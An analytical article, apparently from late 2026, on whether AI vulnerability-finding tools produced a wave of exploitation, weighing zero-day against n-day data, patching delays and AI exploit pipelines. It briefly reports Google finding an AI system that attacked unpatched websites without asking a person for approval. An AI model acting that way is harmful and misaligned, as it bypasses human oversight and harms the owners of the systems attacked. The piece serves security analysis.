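| 30% | 210 | 60 | 270 |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| 70% | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| 90% | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The danger now lasts longer and shifts from zero-days to n-days, which become the larger group available to attackers once each side finds more than 80 per cent of the flaws. Even when both sides find every flaw, attackers are better off than when each side finds 10 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, because real flaws differ in difficulty and value, programmers keep adding new ones, and defenders may search harder than attackers or start earlier.

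Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If so, that code may already be past the peak. But a spring scan of curl with Mythos Preview missed the serious flaw that Anthropic reported in September, which gives some reason for doubt. Most other software has never been searched so thoroughly.

Attackers may move to that other software. Mosk found that after the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing organisations' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. These researchers wanted rewards, but criminals have a similar reason to go where defenders have searched less.

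### Overpredicted, delayed or arriving through n-days

The data up to June support the view that people overpredicted the wave. The number of exploited flaws rose far more slowly than the number of published ones, and attackers did not use more flaws soon after publication. VulnCheck's monthly additions since July are about 2.4 times the 2025 average, far below the 17-fold increase that Chauvin's argument implies. But a doubling within a few months is still a large change, and the claim that exploitation has not grown at all is now wrong.

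FIRST made a more careful version of the same argument in June. It distinguished the large number of new CVEs from the few that attackers use, and expected the work of patching live systems to stay steady for the rest of the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). FIRST was right that attackers would never use most new CVEs, but the number they did use grew, so the forecast of a steady workload now looks too optimistic.

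A delayed wave is plausible because in the spring only defenders had Mythos Preview, and most of its findings were secret. Both conditions are changing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models with hacking skills like those of the best current models may appear during 2027. Every Glasswing finding also becomes a possible n-day once its patch is published, and Anthropic has thousands still to come. But low exploitation figures cannot refute this view unless its supporters say how long the delay should last. A reasonable test would be whether, by the end of 2027, attackers have used more than the usual share of the flaws published in the second half of 2026. If they have not, a delay will be a poor explanation for the missing wave.

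The evidence for a wave of n-day exploitation is already stronger. In a report of 17 November, Google explained why AI suits this work. Finding a zero-day requires searching a whole program, but studying an n-day takes little more than the old code, the new code and the maker's notes, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026). Google had also found an AI system that attacked unpatched websites in this way without asking a person for approval.

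Such exploits have become cheap to write. In November, OpenAI reported reproducing 1,724 known Linux flaws and producing working exploits for 948 of them in 30 hours, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The reported cost was $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per exploit. These exploits only give more control to someone who already has access to a machine, so an attacker would still need a way in.

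Meanwhile, patching has slowed. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026) summarises Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch and had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 39 per cent of exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation before publication or within a month of it, and the median time from publication to exploitation fell to 80 days, from 120 in 2025. This drop supports the expectation from October 2025 that organisations would have less time to patch.

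Zero-days increased too, so n-days don't account for the whole rise. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported that in November CISA listed a zero-day that AI agents had exploited. How much AI contributed to the growth in n-day exploitation is also unclear, since Google offered this only as a possibility and attackers exploited old flaws on a large scale long before language models. Even so, the 2026 figures fit a moderate rise, mostly from n-days, better than they fit no wave at all or one still entirely in the future. If Chauvin is right about dense search, zero-days should eventually become scarcer in well-searched software, while n-days will remain a problem as long as people are slow to patch.
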